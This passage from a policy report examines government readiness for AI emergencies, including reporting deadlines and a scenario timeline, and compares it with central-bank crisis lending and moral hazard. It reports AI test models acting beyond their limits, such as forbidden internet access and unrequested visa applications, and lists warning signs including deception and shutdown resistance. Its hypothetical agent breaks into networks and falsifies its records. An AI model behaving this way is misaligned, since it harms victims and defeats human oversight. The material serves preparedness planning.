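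The SI Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force commissioned a study from the President's science advisers on three kinds of risk: threats to cybersecurity and infrastructure, threats to biosecurity, and problems with model control and accountability. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The SI Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

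They did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, and the agreement that AI executives signed with Trump in September is voluntary. The SI Force can therefore investigate, coordinate and recommend, but any emergency order would have to come from an agency with its own legal authority.

The SI Force also lacks an obvious member, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs cyber defence for most civilian federal agencies (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). In November the Justice Department formed its own task force, which serves as its main link to the SI Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). That month the SI Force discussed having critical industries report AI-powered cyberattacks. The law behind cyber information-sharing was due to expire in December (Constantin,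 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). It protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical details of attacks, so letting it lapse would make them more cautious just when officials want them to share more.

CNAS wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to take the lead on AI risks. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. But Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave the most important decision, which models count as "covered frontier models", to the National Security Agency. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from that month, describes CAISI's future as uncertain and its parent institute's role under the order as purely consultative. The NSA has more technical staff than CAISI and easier access to secrets. However, companies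 and foreign governments may hesitate to give early warnings to a spy agency that can exploit unrepaired software flaws for its own purposes.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. It researches and tests advanced models, mostly by agreement with their developers, and is not a regulator. The National Cyber Security Centre would advise victims of an attack. Neither CAISI nor the British institute can order a developer to stop a model, but both employ people who could tell an official whether such an order makes sense.

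The result is a set of partial answers to the gaps found in 2024 and 2025.

| Gap | Steps taken by late 2026 | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning from developers | The SI Force is building a reporting system | It rests on a voluntary agreement |
| Experts at short notice | The White House ordered first steps towards a reserve | It set no size, budget or start date |
| A single agency in charge of AI risks | The SI Force coordinates policy | CISA is not a member, and CAISI's role is unsettled |
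| Links between AI companies and cyber defenders | The Treasury is to lead a clearinghouse for software flaws | The Treasury is new to AI security |

### RAND's exercise

An exercise can expose missing preparations with less harm than an emergency would. RAND, an American research organisation, developed its Day After exercises for nuclear and cyber crises in the 1990s. Players act as senior officials, receive news of a crisis in stages and have to agree on advice for the president. *Infinite Potential: Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) applies the method to a loss of control over AI. The players are senior members of the US National Security Council, responding to deadly cyberattacks that disrupt infrastructure. At first they do not know whether a foreign state, criminals or AI systems acting on their own are responsible.

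The right response depends heavily on whether a country or a runaway AI system is behind the attacks. Retaliating against an uninvolved country could start a war, whereas stopping a runaway system might require that country's help. The players had no fast way to identify the attacker, no prepared options for containing AI systems that had spread, and no established channels for talking to foreign governments.

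RAND wrote the scenario, so the exercise can't show how likely such a crisis is, and players under time pressure may behave differently from a real cabinet. The exercise is better evidence about preparation, because if experienced people can't name the team that would identify the attacker, a real council probably couldn't either. An exercise for a response team should also have engineers examine realistic records, since a discussion among senior officials doesn't test whether anyone can do the technical work.

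### Two bodies without a statute

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and slowed thousands of computers until they were almost unusable. University researchers soon worked out how to stop it and emailed instructions, but some sites had disconnected to protect themselves and could not receive them. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency was funding a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, the first computer emergency response team.

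The centre took reports in confidence, worked with manufacturers on repairs and published advice that anybody could follow, but it could not give anyone orders. Other countries and companies set up similar teams, which had trouble coordinating when another worm struck in 1989. In 1990 several teams founded an international forum, which now links hundreds of them. A security engineer in one country can use it to find a trusted counterpart in another without going through either foreign ministry.

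The shorter-lived Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major cyber incidents after they happened, much as crash investigators do for aircraft. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021. Its members came from government and private companies, and it had no power to demand documents. It still published a severe report in 2024 on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, which it considered preventable. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies. The board had been the government's closest model for the AI incident reviews that CNAS called for ten months later.

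A response body can work without a statute. Carnegie Mellon's centre had none, but it had a contract, a home outside the government and users who relied on its advice throughout the year. A statute could have stopped one department from dismissing the review board overnight, but it can't guarantee staff or money. CISA has a statute, and by June 2026, according to Horizon, it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

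Reviewers need legal protection more than responders do. Their work mainly helps the next victim, so nobody calls for it during an attack, and an honest review may embarrass powerful companies or officials. An AI review board should therefore have fixed terms, a budget and the power to demand documents. Useful everyday work, such as testing models and helping with small incidents, would protect responders and keep them in practice. The SI Force has neither kind of protection, because a president created it and can dissolve it.

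### How the Federal Reserve lent dollars abroad

Financial panics cross borders too, and central banks have a well-tested way of helping one another. Before 2008, European banks had borrowed heavily in dollars. When their lenders withdrew, the banks needed dollars, but the European Central Bank could create only euros. The Federal Reserve supplied the dollars through swap lines, which are agreements between two central banks to exchange currencies and reverse the exchange later.

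Suppose a euro is worth $1.25 and the European Central Bank needs $10 billion for three months. It gives the Fed €8 billion and receives the dollars, which it lends to banks in Europe. Three months later it returns the $10 billion, plus $50 million in interest at a 2% annual rate, and takes back its €8 billion, even if the exchange rate has changed. The European Central Bank chooses the borrowers, takes their collateral and bears the loss if one of them fails. The Fed only has to trust another central bank, so it can get dollars to banks it has never examined.

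Borrowing through these lines reached about $580 billion in December 2008. By then the Fed had removed the borrowing limits for the euro area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan, a step much like the British government's letter of 1866. In the spring of 2020, borrowing peaked at about $450 billion. The foreign central banks repaid the dollars with interest.

Fourteen foreign central banks had access to Fed swap lines in each crisis, 2008 and 2020. The Fed turned down requests from Iceland and Indonesia in 2008, and China, India and most developing countries had no swap line in either year. In March 2020 the Fed added a programme that let other central banks borrow dollars against American government bonds they already held. This helped countries with large reserves, but the poorest countries had few bonds to pledge.

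### What governments could share in an AI crisis

Warnings are the easiest thing to share, because a government can send them to others without having less for itself. The forum of computer emergency teams could already distribute technical alerts. To keep attackers from learning about unrepaired flaws, governments should agree beforehand which facts to share with everyone, which to share only with trusted teams, and when to make the restricted facts public.

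Experts are hard to share across borders. Partner countries can lend them to one another only when they are not all under attack at once, and clearance rules keep most foreigners away from classified evidence. A partner country's specialists could more easily examine unclassified records remotely, and each country could decide before a crisis which records to let them see.

Access to a strong defensive model is the closest match for a swap line. An American developer would have to vet 7,000 organisations to cover 500 hospitals and utilities in each of 14 countries. It could instead deal with one public institution in each country, which would choose the local users, monitor them and answer for any misuse. That institution would know its own hospitals much as the European Central Bank knows its banks. The developer could end everyone's access when the emergency was over, although it couldn't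 take back what a dishonest user had learned.

Partners would want such terms in writing, because the June 2026 order cut off every foreign user without notice. In return they could offer testing staff, spare chips or early reports of attacks. But a written agreement would do little to protect them if Washington could override it with an export order, so it would have to include the licence.

Some countries would still be left out. They could run open-weight models on their own machines, as Hugging Face did, and no foreign government could withdraw a copy they had already downloaded. Excluding them endangers other countries too, because attackers can take over poorly defended computers in one country and use them against another. Tested patches and basic advice should therefore go to every country, including rivals.

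### China's emergency plan

China is the most important country outside the Fed's swap network, and any worldwide response to an AI crisis would probably need its help. In February 2025 its leaders issued a revised National Emergency Response Plan, a general framework for natural disasters, accidents, epidemics and threats to public order. The plan ranks emergencies by severity and divides responsibility between local and central authorities. It includes AI security among the risks officials have to watch, alongside cyber and data security.

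Because the plan mentions AI, Chinese officials could handle an AI incident through the system they already use for floods and epidemics, without having to invent a chain of command. But the plan is general, and a provincial official could not learn from it how to recognise that a model has escaped control or which machines to disconnect. China would need technical teams for that, as the United States does.

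CNAS recommends working with adversaries on how to respond to AI incidents as they happen, which would address one of the shortages RAND's players faced. American and Chinese teams could start with a phone number that somebody always answers, an agreed format for a first message and a test call every few months. If an American model began attacking Chinese hospitals, Beijing would have good reason to doubt an assurance that nobody had ordered the attack. The first message should therefore include technical details that Chinese engineers could check on their own machines, such as the addresses the system was using and how it got in.

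## Speed: how quickly help arrives

A test call to Beijing every few months would measure one of the delays in an international response. The total delay in any emergency has five parts: noticing the problem, reporting it, deciding what to do, acting on the decision, and waiting for the action to take effect. Speeding up a stage that takes an hour achieves little if another takes a week.

| Stage | In a bank run | In an AI emergency |
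|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The bank or its supervisor sees unusual withdrawals | A developer, user or victim sees that a system is misbehaving |
| Reporting | The bank asks the central bank for a loan | The developer or victim tells the authorities |
| Deciding | The central bank judges the borrower and its collateral | Officials judge the danger and choose an order or some other help |
| Acting | The bank hands over collateral and receives money | The developer, data centre or response team carries out the decision |
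| Taking effect | Depositors stop withdrawing | The system stops, or users get a working substitute |

In a financial panic, as in May 1866, a decision can take effect before anybody acts on it.

### How fast the Federal Reserve has lent

Since 2007, the Fed's main emergency programmes have opened between one day and 14 weeks after it announced them. Many of the announcement dates appear in *Federal Reserve System*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, and in the New York Fed's *Federal Reserve 13(3) Facilities Announced during COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020).

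| Programme | Whom it helped | Announced | Opened or first used | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term Auction Facility | Banks | 12 December 2007 | 17 December 2007 | 5 |
| Term Securities Lending Facility | Securities dealers | 11 March 2008 | 27 March 2008 | 16 |
| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | Securities dealers | 16 March 2008 | 17 March 2008 | 1 |
| Loans to buy money market funds' assets | Banks, and through them the funds | 19 September 2008 | 22 September 2008 | 3 |
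| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Companies with short-term debts | 7 October 2008 | 27 October 2008 | 20 |
| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility | Investors in bundled loans | 25 November 2008 | 3 March 2009 | 98 |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility, revived | Companies with short-term debts | 17 March 2020 | 14 April 2020 | 28 |
| Primary Dealer Credit Facility, revived | Securities dealers | 17 March 2020 | 20 March 2020 | 3 |
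| Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility | Banks, and through them the funds | 18 March 2020 | 23 March 2020 | 5 |
| Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facility | Holders of existing company bonds | 23 March 2020 | 12 May 2020 (bond funds); 16 June 2020 (single bonds) | 50; 85 |
| Primary Market Corporate Credit Facility | Companies issuing new bonds | 23 March 2020 | 29 June 2020 | 98 |
| Bank Term Funding Program | Banks | 12 March 2023 | By 15 March 2023 | 3 at most |

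Every programme that opened within a week lent to banks or securities dealers, which already did business with the Fed. According to American Action Forum, the first programme of cash loans to dealers began on 17 March 2008, the day after the Fed announced it. The Term Securities Lending Facility lent dealers government bonds by auction instead of cash, and Federal Reserve History's *Federal Reserve Credit Programs During the Meltdown* puts the first auction 16 days after the announcement. The slowest programmes were for companies and investors that did not normally borrow from the Fed, so officials first had to write new terms and, for the bond purchases, create a separate legal entity.

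Programmes that had been run before did not always open faster the next time. The Commercial Paper Funding Facility took 20 days to open in 2008, according to the New York Fed's *Credit and Liquidity Programs Archive*, and 28 days in 2020, by the dates in Bloomberg's *Fed Is All In*, although officials had the old design to copy. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a compute reserve would open faster for hospitals that already had accounts on its machines than for those only named in a plan.

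### The announcement of 23 March 2020

In early March 2020, investors frightened by the pandemic sold company bonds to raise cash. As the bonds' prices fell, credit spreads (the extra yearly interest investors demand for holding a company's bond instead of a government bond) rose sharply. At eight in the morning on 23 March, the Fed announced that it would buy company bonds for the first time.

Corporate bond prices recovered long before the Federal Reserve bought any corporate bonds in 2020. Boyarchenko, Kovner and Shachar (2021), in *It's what you say and what you buy*, found that average spreads fell by almost one percentage point within three days. By the end of June, companies with good credit ratings had issued more than $702 billion of new bonds, nearly twice as much as by the same point in 2019.

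The Fed set a joint limit of $750 billion for its two bond programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve: Emergency Lending in Response to COVID-19*. The New York Fed's *Federal Reserve Special Facilities Initiated in Response to COVID-19* (2021) shows that the programme for existing bonds peaked at $14.32 billion and that nobody used the one for new bonds. That peak was less than 2% of the joint limit.

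In *The Fed Takes on Corporate Credit Risk*, Gilchrist, Wei and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the announcement. The Fed had promised to buy only bonds maturing within five years, so they compared shorter and longer bonds issued by the same companies, since news about a company's prospects should affect both. They measured spreads in the two days before the announcement and over the two, five and ten days after it.

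| Fall in credit spread after 23 March 2020, in percentage points | 2 days | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer bonds, which the Fed would not buy | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Additional fall for bonds it might buy | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The panic itself explains much of the second row, though it looks like the effect of the promise to buy. Investors who needed cash had first sold short-term bonds of safe companies, because those were the easiest to sell. Those bonds had fallen unusually far, so they had the most to regain once people calmed down. When Gilchrist and colleagues allowed for this, they found no significant gap between bonds just inside the five-year limit and bonds just outside it. They conclude that the announcement made investors generally more willing to take risks, and that it mattered little which bonds the Fed had promised to buy.

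This finding makes it harder to attribute the announcement effect to the bond programmes. The Fed had announced other measures that same morning, including more purchases of mortgage securities and loans to investors in bundled debts, and it had been buying government bonds for a week. Congress was about to pass the CARES Act. Comparing two bonds from the same company removes the effect of news that moves both equally, but if the Fed calmed the whole market, the comparison removes that effect too. There is strong evidence that prices recovered before the Fed bought any company bonds, but only weak evidence for how much its promise to buy them contributed.

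The purchases themselves also helped. Boyarchenko and colleagues estimate that the spread on a bond fell by a further 0.06 percentage points around each date when the Fed bought it. Investors had responded to the announcement, but some of the firms that keep the market running waited for the purchases. Dealers that did not belong to a bank had withdrawn from riskier bonds in March and came back only when the Fed began buying in May.

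### A bank that could not borrow in time

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and their investors. About 94% of the money was above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and hoped to raise $2.25 billion from investors. It had a commitment for only $500 million of that.

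Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion the next day, almost a quarter of all deposits, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). That evening and the following morning, the bank told its supervisors to expect more than $100 billion in further withdrawals on 10 March. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the official review, attributes the speed partly to social media and to a close network of investors who withdrew together.

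The bank owned many securities it could have pledged for a loan, but it had done little to prepare to borrow against them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the official review, the bank had placed little collateral at the discount window, the Fed's ordinary channel for lending to banks. It had also never made a test transaction there, and it could not quickly move securities to the Fed from the institutions that held them.

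According to Scott and Kortje's *Lender of Last Resort: Lessons from the 2023 Banking Crisis* (2025), on the afternoon of 9 March the bank first asked the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco for $20 billion. That lender, which is owned by its member banks, raises money by selling bonds, and it was too late in the day to sell enough. The bank then asked the lender to pass $20 billion of collateral to the Fed, but the lender could not finish the paperwork in time.

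Finally, Silicon Valley Bank asked BNY Mellon, which held some of its securities, to send $20 billion of them to the Fed. BNY Mellon's own deadline had passed, but it agreed to try. The Fed required a test transfer first, but its transfer system closed at 7 pm Eastern time, before anyone could complete one. The Fed declined to keep the system open. The securities arrived on Friday morning, and California's regulator closed the bank at 8:15 am Pacific time, before it opened for business.

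A successful transfer on Thursday would probably not have saved the bank, because $20 billion was only about a fifth of what customers were expected to withdraw on Friday. According to the official review, better preparation might have slowed the failure but probably would not have prevented it. Scott and Kortje consider the bank solvent, but its long-term securities were worth $15.1 billion less than their value in its accounts, a gap nearly as large as its $16 billion of shareholders' equity. Still, banks should learn how to send collateral in advance, because they may have only an evening to arrange a loan.

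Supervisors had told the bank in November 2021 that it was not testing its emergency sources of money properly, and sixteen months later it had only partly fixed the problem. The Fed could also have been more flexible, since it extended the system's hours for Signature Bank the next day. Signature still failed that weekend.

Hospitals that expect to use a compute reserve should therefore practise at least twice a year by switching a real task to the reserve's model, checking the results and recording how long the change took. A test could reveal an expired password, or a contract that only an absent manager can sign. The reserve's managers should not count a hospital as protected until it has passed a test. The government can also test its emergency orders by calling a data centre at 3 am and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can disconnect a machine.

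On Sunday 12 March, the Treasury, the Fed and the deposit insurer promised to protect all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors. The Fed also announced the Bank Term Funding Program. According to MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the program offered banks loans of up to a year and valued their securities at face value instead of the lower market price. Wolf Street's *Fed Loaned $160 Billion to Banks and $142 billion to FDIC* calculates that banks borrowed about $12 billion from it in the first week. GAO reports that the figure was about $74 billion by 19 April. The announcement did not stop every run. First Republic Bank lost more than $100 billion of deposits in the first quarter, mostly after Silicon Valley Bank failed. It borrowed heavily from the Fed and received $30 billion in deposits from larger banks, but still failed on 1 May.

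### How long each stage takes with AI

Noticing the problem may be the slowest stage of a response. OpenAI began stopping its runaway tests in July 2026 on the day a security alert exposed them, but one of its teams had seen forbidden internet access about seven weeks earlier. To shorten this stage, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a warning method from intelligence agencies. They list seven signs to watch for, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised attempts to acquire resources. Their scale runs from level 0, with no signs anywhere, to level 5, when people can no longer correct the system.

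The list could help a night engineer recognise that an odd log entry matters. The scale is better for tracking trends over months, because several of its levels depend on how many incidents have occurred across different companies. A single very dangerous system might take the world from level 1 to level 5 in a day. An engineer also needs a rule for individual systems, such as pausing any that opens an unauthorised connection.

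Reporting is the only stage with legal deadlines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state laws with European rules and finds that their deadlines vary widely.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, S.B. 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
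| EU Code of Practice | In use by developers that signed it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | 15 days |

The EU's code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. All of these time limits start only when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to suspect it, so they don't help companies notice incidents sooner. A 15-day limit gives a government time to study an incident and improve its rules, but it's far too long if the government might have to intervene. The EU code's five-day limit for reporting security breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, would also give thieves plenty of time to copy the weights.

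Officials can decide and act much faster than this. Anthropic reportedly had about 90 minutes' notice of the export order in June 2026, and it switched both models off by the end of the day. The timing shows how quickly a developer can obey, but not how long officials had been considering the order.

Going to court adds time if somebody refuses. A judge can rule on an urgent request within hours, and in the Coreflood case of 2011 the order came about a day after the Justice Department filed its complaint. But investigators had been preparing that case for much longer. A team facing a new AI system would have to collect evidence while the harm continued.

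Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. An automatic circuit breaker avoids this delay because people decide in advance when it should operate. It also does not need to wait for someone to report the problem, but it still has to detect it.

### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose that at 10 pm on a Friday, an AI agent starts using stolen passwords to break into other organisations' networks. A large developer runs the agent on machines it rents in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into three organisations an hour and falsifies its activity records. The developer has to report within 72 hours, as the FRONTIER Act would require. Officials can give orders to the developer but not to the data centre. The other times in the table are assumptions.

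| Hour | Time | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday, 10 pm | | The agent breaks into its first network |
| 5 | Saturday, 3 am | Noticing | A monitor flags strange traffic, and the night engineer records it as a fault |
| 14 | Saturday, noon | Noticing | A hospital complains, and the developer suspects its agent |
| 86 | Tuesday, noon | Reporting | After days of checking falsified records, the developer reports at the deadline |
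| 92 | Tuesday, 6 pm | Deciding | Specialists confirm the danger, and officials order a shutdown |
| 94 | Tuesday, 8 pm | Acting | The developer finds that its controls no longer work, and the data centre asks for a court order |
| 106 | Wednesday, 8 am | Acting | A judge signs the order, and staff disconnect the machines |
| 107 | Wednesday, 9 am | Taking effect | The response team confirms that the attacks have stopped |

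By then the agent has broken into about 320 organisations. Reporting takes 72 of the 107 hours. Under the Kill Switch Act's 15-day reporting limit, the incident could last 395 hours and affect nearly 1,200 organisations. California's 24-hour rule would cut the 107 hours to 59 if the developer recognised that patients' lives were in danger.

A phone call to the authorities within an hour of the hospital's complaint would save 71 hours. Letting officials order the data centre to disconnect the machines without first going to a judge would save about 12. Officials take only six hours to issue the order in this example, although most of the debate about emergency powers concerns the order itself. Legislators should also require companies to phone in a suspected emergency within an hour, even if they are unsure, and let them send the detailed report later. Companies would raise many false alarms,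 so the law should not treat an early call as an admission of fault.

Suppose the government and the developer had prepared for all this. The engineer calls a duty officer an hour after the monitor's alert, officials issue a short order two hours later, the data centre disconnects the machines within another hour, and the team takes one more hour to confirm the result. The incident ends after ten hours, with about 30 organisations affected. Noticing the incident is now the slowest stage, at five hours, and better monitoring would shorten it much more than new legal powers would.

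The developer could also have asked the data centre to disconnect its machines at noon on Saturday, without waiting for any official. Most of the delay in the example comes from the developer's decision to investigate first. Real companies may act sooner, as OpenAI did once it understood its problem. However, an agent that can copy itself elsewhere could keep attacking after Wednesday. Nobody has good data on how long each stage would take, so the example is most useful for comparing the stages.

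### Whether an announcement could be enough

An announcement alone could calm an AI crisis only if fear was causing most of the harm. The closest case is a government guarantee for a sound AI company that is short of cash, because even before the government paid anything, the guarantee might keep suppliers and customers from leaving.

If a widely used model disappeared, a promise of substitutes for everybody would be harder to believe than the Fed's promise to buy bonds in 2020. The Fed's limit for its bond programmes was about 50 times what it eventually bought, and no chip reserve could be that much larger than the demand for it. In a wave of cyberattacks, announcing help might prevent some hasty patching, but it would not repair the flaw that the attackers were using. An announcement would also do nothing to stop an escaped AI system.

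Even when an announcement can help, officials should wait to make it until the help is ready. Silicon Valley Bank announced that it needed new capital when it had secured less than a quarter of it, and customers began rushing to withdraw their deposits the next morning. Before a government promises hospitals a replacement model, it should have that model running and staff ready to connect the first hospitals that call.

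## Moral hazard: whether a promised rescue makes people careless

A backstop can change people's behavior long before anyone uses it. After the panic of 1866, Thomson Hankey, a director and former Governor of the Bank of England, called Bagehot's view that the Bank had a duty to lend the "most mischievous doctrine ever broached in the monetary or banking world". He feared that bankers who counted on the Bank would keep too little cash of their own. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. A promise of help does more harm than good if it causes enough extra accidents.

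### Hankey's attack and Bagehot's answer

Hankey thought the Bank of England should behave like any other well-managed bank, keeping about a third of its deposits in cash, bearing a fair share of any sudden drain, and leaving other bankers to look after themselves. He doubted the Bank could hold enough idle money for every emergency, and thought it would be unwise to try. John Hubbard, another former Governor, told the House of Commons in July 1866 that bankers had no right to expect the government to supply a reserve they should have provided for themselves.

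Bagehot reprinted Hankey's attack in *Lombard Street* and gave four replies. First, Britain relied on a single central reserve, whether or not that was a good system. Second, nobody else had spare cash to lend. In the worst days of 1866, new borrowers could not raise £50,000 outside the Bank, even against government bonds. Third, the other London banks did not follow Hankey's rule. A reserve of a third of the joint-stock banks' deposits would have been £30 million, but all the private deposits at the Bank of England came to only £18 million. Fourth, most emergency loans went to merchants and bill brokers, so Hankey was wrong to treat them mainly as a favour to bankers.

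These replies show that Britain needed the Bank's loans, but not that the loans were harmless. Bagehot's third point even gives Hankey some support, since the joint-stock banks may have kept so little cash because they expected the Bank to help. Bagehot's lending rules were a better answer, because a high rate makes it expensive to rely on the central bank and refusing bad security leaves reckless bankers to fail. Elsewhere in *Lombard Street* he warned that propping up a bad bank prevents a good one from taking its place. Both men saw the danger, but Bagehot thought it was unrealistic to avoid it by refusing everybody.

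### After the refusal of Overend, Gurney

London's bill brokers relied on the Bank of England in the 1850s. The estimated value of bills in circulation rose from £66 million in 1852 to at least £180 million in 1857. Overend, Gurney alone borrowed £1.8 million from the Bank in three days of the 1857 panic. In 1858 the Bank restricted its lending to the brokers, and its refusal to save Overend in 1866 showed that it was serious about the restriction.

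Bank Underground's *Unto us a lender of last resort is born* (2016) explains that the restriction also made brokers keep larger reserves, which cut Overend's profits and may have pushed it into the risky lending that ruined it. A rule that discourages one kind of risk can lead a company to take another to make up the lost profit.

Flandreau and Ugolini (2011), in *Where It All Began*, used the Bank's ledgers to find out how it lent so much in 1866 without encouraging more recklessness. In May 1866, the month of the crisis, the Bank bought £10.3 million of bills, nearly five times as much as in May 1865. Bill brokers, who did not normally come to the Bank, took about a third of the cash.

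The ledgers show that the Bank kept track of the people it dealt with, although some earlier historians had described this lending as anonymous and based only on the collateral. A bill carried the names of the merchants and bankers who had promised to pay it. The Bank had no legal claim on the goods behind the bill, so the bill's value depended on their credit. On 3 May 1866, a week before the panic, the Bank rejected 13 of the 202 bills it was offered. If the firm that had promised to pay a bill defaulted, the Bank demanded the money from whoever had brought the bill in. A customer who could not pay lost access to the Bank, a serious threat when nobody else would lend in a panic.

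Flandreau and Ugolini conclude that this monitoring, backed by the threat of exclusion, kept moral hazard in check. Their later *The Crisis of 1866* adds that London's money market suffered no comparable disruption until 2007. But we can't tell from the ledgers why brokers became more careful, or how much the refusal to rescue Overend contributed. British banks were also merging and opening more branches, which made them more resilient.

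After the refusal, the Bank could still rescue a large firm, and in 1890 it organised a rescue of Barings, a merchant bank that had guaranteed bills held throughout the market. Flandreau and Ugolini attribute the different treatment to the firms' different positions in that market. Barings' partners remained personally liable for its debts, so the rescue protected holders of its bills much more than those responsible for its mistakes.

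### Guarantees and bailouts

Researchers can't measure moral hazard just by comparing rescued banks with others, because a bank may need rescuing after taking risks or after bad luck. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, approached the problem through banks' expectations of rescue. Suppose a bank's future is worth 100 to its owners, and a riskier set of loans would earn them an extra 1.5 but add two percentage points to the chance that the bank gets into trouble. If the owners expect no rescue, the added risk costs them 2 on average, so they turn the loans down. If they think a troubled bank has an even chance of a bailout, the added risk costs them only 1 on average, so they make the loans.

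Dam and Koetter studied German banks from 1995 to 2006. An earlier version of their paper, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), describes 3,517 banks, of which about 8% were in distress in an average year. Most of the distressed banks received new capital from their banking association's insurance fund, and the rest had to merge with another bank. Dam and Koetter first used regional politics and other local conditions to estimate each bank's chance of a bailout if it got into trouble. They then tested whether banks with a better chance got into trouble more often. In the published results, raising bailout expectations by two standard deviations, roughly the difference between a low and a high expectation, increased the yearly probability of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%.

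The method works only if regional politics affects rescues without directly affecting risk. This assumption is debatable in Germany, where local governments own many savings banks and politicians might press a bank to make risky loans as well as to accept help. Dam and Koetter also had to assume that every bank that received capital would have disappeared without it.

They also found that some supervisory actions reduced moral hazard. Measures aimed directly at a bank's managers worked best, penalties helped somewhat, and warnings didn't help.

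A cleaner test came when Germany withdrew a guarantee. Local governments had guaranteed the debts of their savings banks, but in 2001, after private banks complained, the European Commission and the German government agreed to end the guarantee by 2005. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) compared the savings banks with other German banks that never had the guarantee. The savings banks cut off their riskiest borrowers and reduced their average loan by about 17%. They also charged their remaining customers nearly half a percentage point more in interest, even though these customers were safer. The other banks did not change in this way.

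Investors also demanded a higher premium on savings banks' bonds right after the announcement, while the premium on other banks' bonds stayed the same. An earlier version of the paper presents the link between guarantees and risk as causal, and the comparison with other banks makes that convincing. But this guarantee was unusually generous, since it was permanent and covered practically everything the banks owed. Some of the borrowers who lost their loans may also have been sound businesses, in which case the fall in risk was not entirely a gain.

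In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (2014), Duchin and Sosyura studied how American banks behaved after the Treasury invested about $205 billion in more than 700 of them in response to the 2008 crisis. They compared applicants that the government approved with applicants it did not, and used the banks' political connections to separate the effect of the money from the government's reasons for choosing them. Approved banks made riskier loans and bought riskier securities. They did so mostly within the categories that regulators use to measure risk, so their official ratios improved while their chance of failure rose. However, the government wanted these banks to lend, so it may have intended some of the extra risk.

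Expectations of a rescue can also spread beyond the banks that receive one. When creditors expect to bear losses, bad news for a company's shareholders should lower the price of its debt too. The economists Hett and Schmidt found that this link between share prices and debt prices weakened for American financial firms after the rescue of Bear Stearns, and almost disappeared after Lehman Brothers failed. The change was strongest at investment banks and large institutions, and they found nothing comparable outside finance. Creditors seem to have learned less from Lehman's failure than from the government's rescue of AIG the next day and of many other firms within weeks.

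Governments can reverse some of this. *Effects of the EU Resolution Framework on Moral Hazard and Market Discipline* examines European rules that make it easier to close a failing bank at its investors' expense. Banks that could previously have expected a bailout reduced their risk more than other banks did. Europe was also tightening bank supervision at the time, so it is harder to attribute the change to the resolution rules alone.

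This evidence largely supports Hankey's fear about guarantees and bailouts. But the studies measure the extra risk that banks took, not the damage that rescues prevented, so they can't show that the banks should have been left to fail.

### Short loans against collateral

Bagehot's kind of loan is different because the borrower must repay it soon and the lender holds assets as collateral until then. There is less evidence on whether such loans make banks careless. In the year before the 1930 panic, a larger share of banks suspended operations in the Atlanta Fed's half of Mississippi than in the St. Louis Fed's half. The Atlanta Fed lent more freely, which might have made its banks less careful, but this is one year's difference in one state.

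Better evidence comes from Europe's government debt crisis, which began in 2010. In *Who Borrows from the Lender of Last Resort?* (2016), Drechsler and colleagues used records of the European Central Bank's lending and collateral to show that banks with little capital borrowed more than stronger banks and pledged riskier assets. They also used the loans to buy risky assets, including the bonds of governments in financial trouble, so these assets moved from strong banks to weak ones.

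A secured loan can encourage risk-taking when the central bank lends more against the collateral than private lenders would. Suppose private lenders would advance 70 against a troubled government's bond worth 100, while the central bank would advance 90. A commercial bank that borrows from the central bank then needs only 10 of its own money to buy the bond, instead of 30. It doubles its money if the price rises by 10. If the price falls by 30, it loses three times what it put in, and a bank with little capital may leave its creditors to bear the difference.

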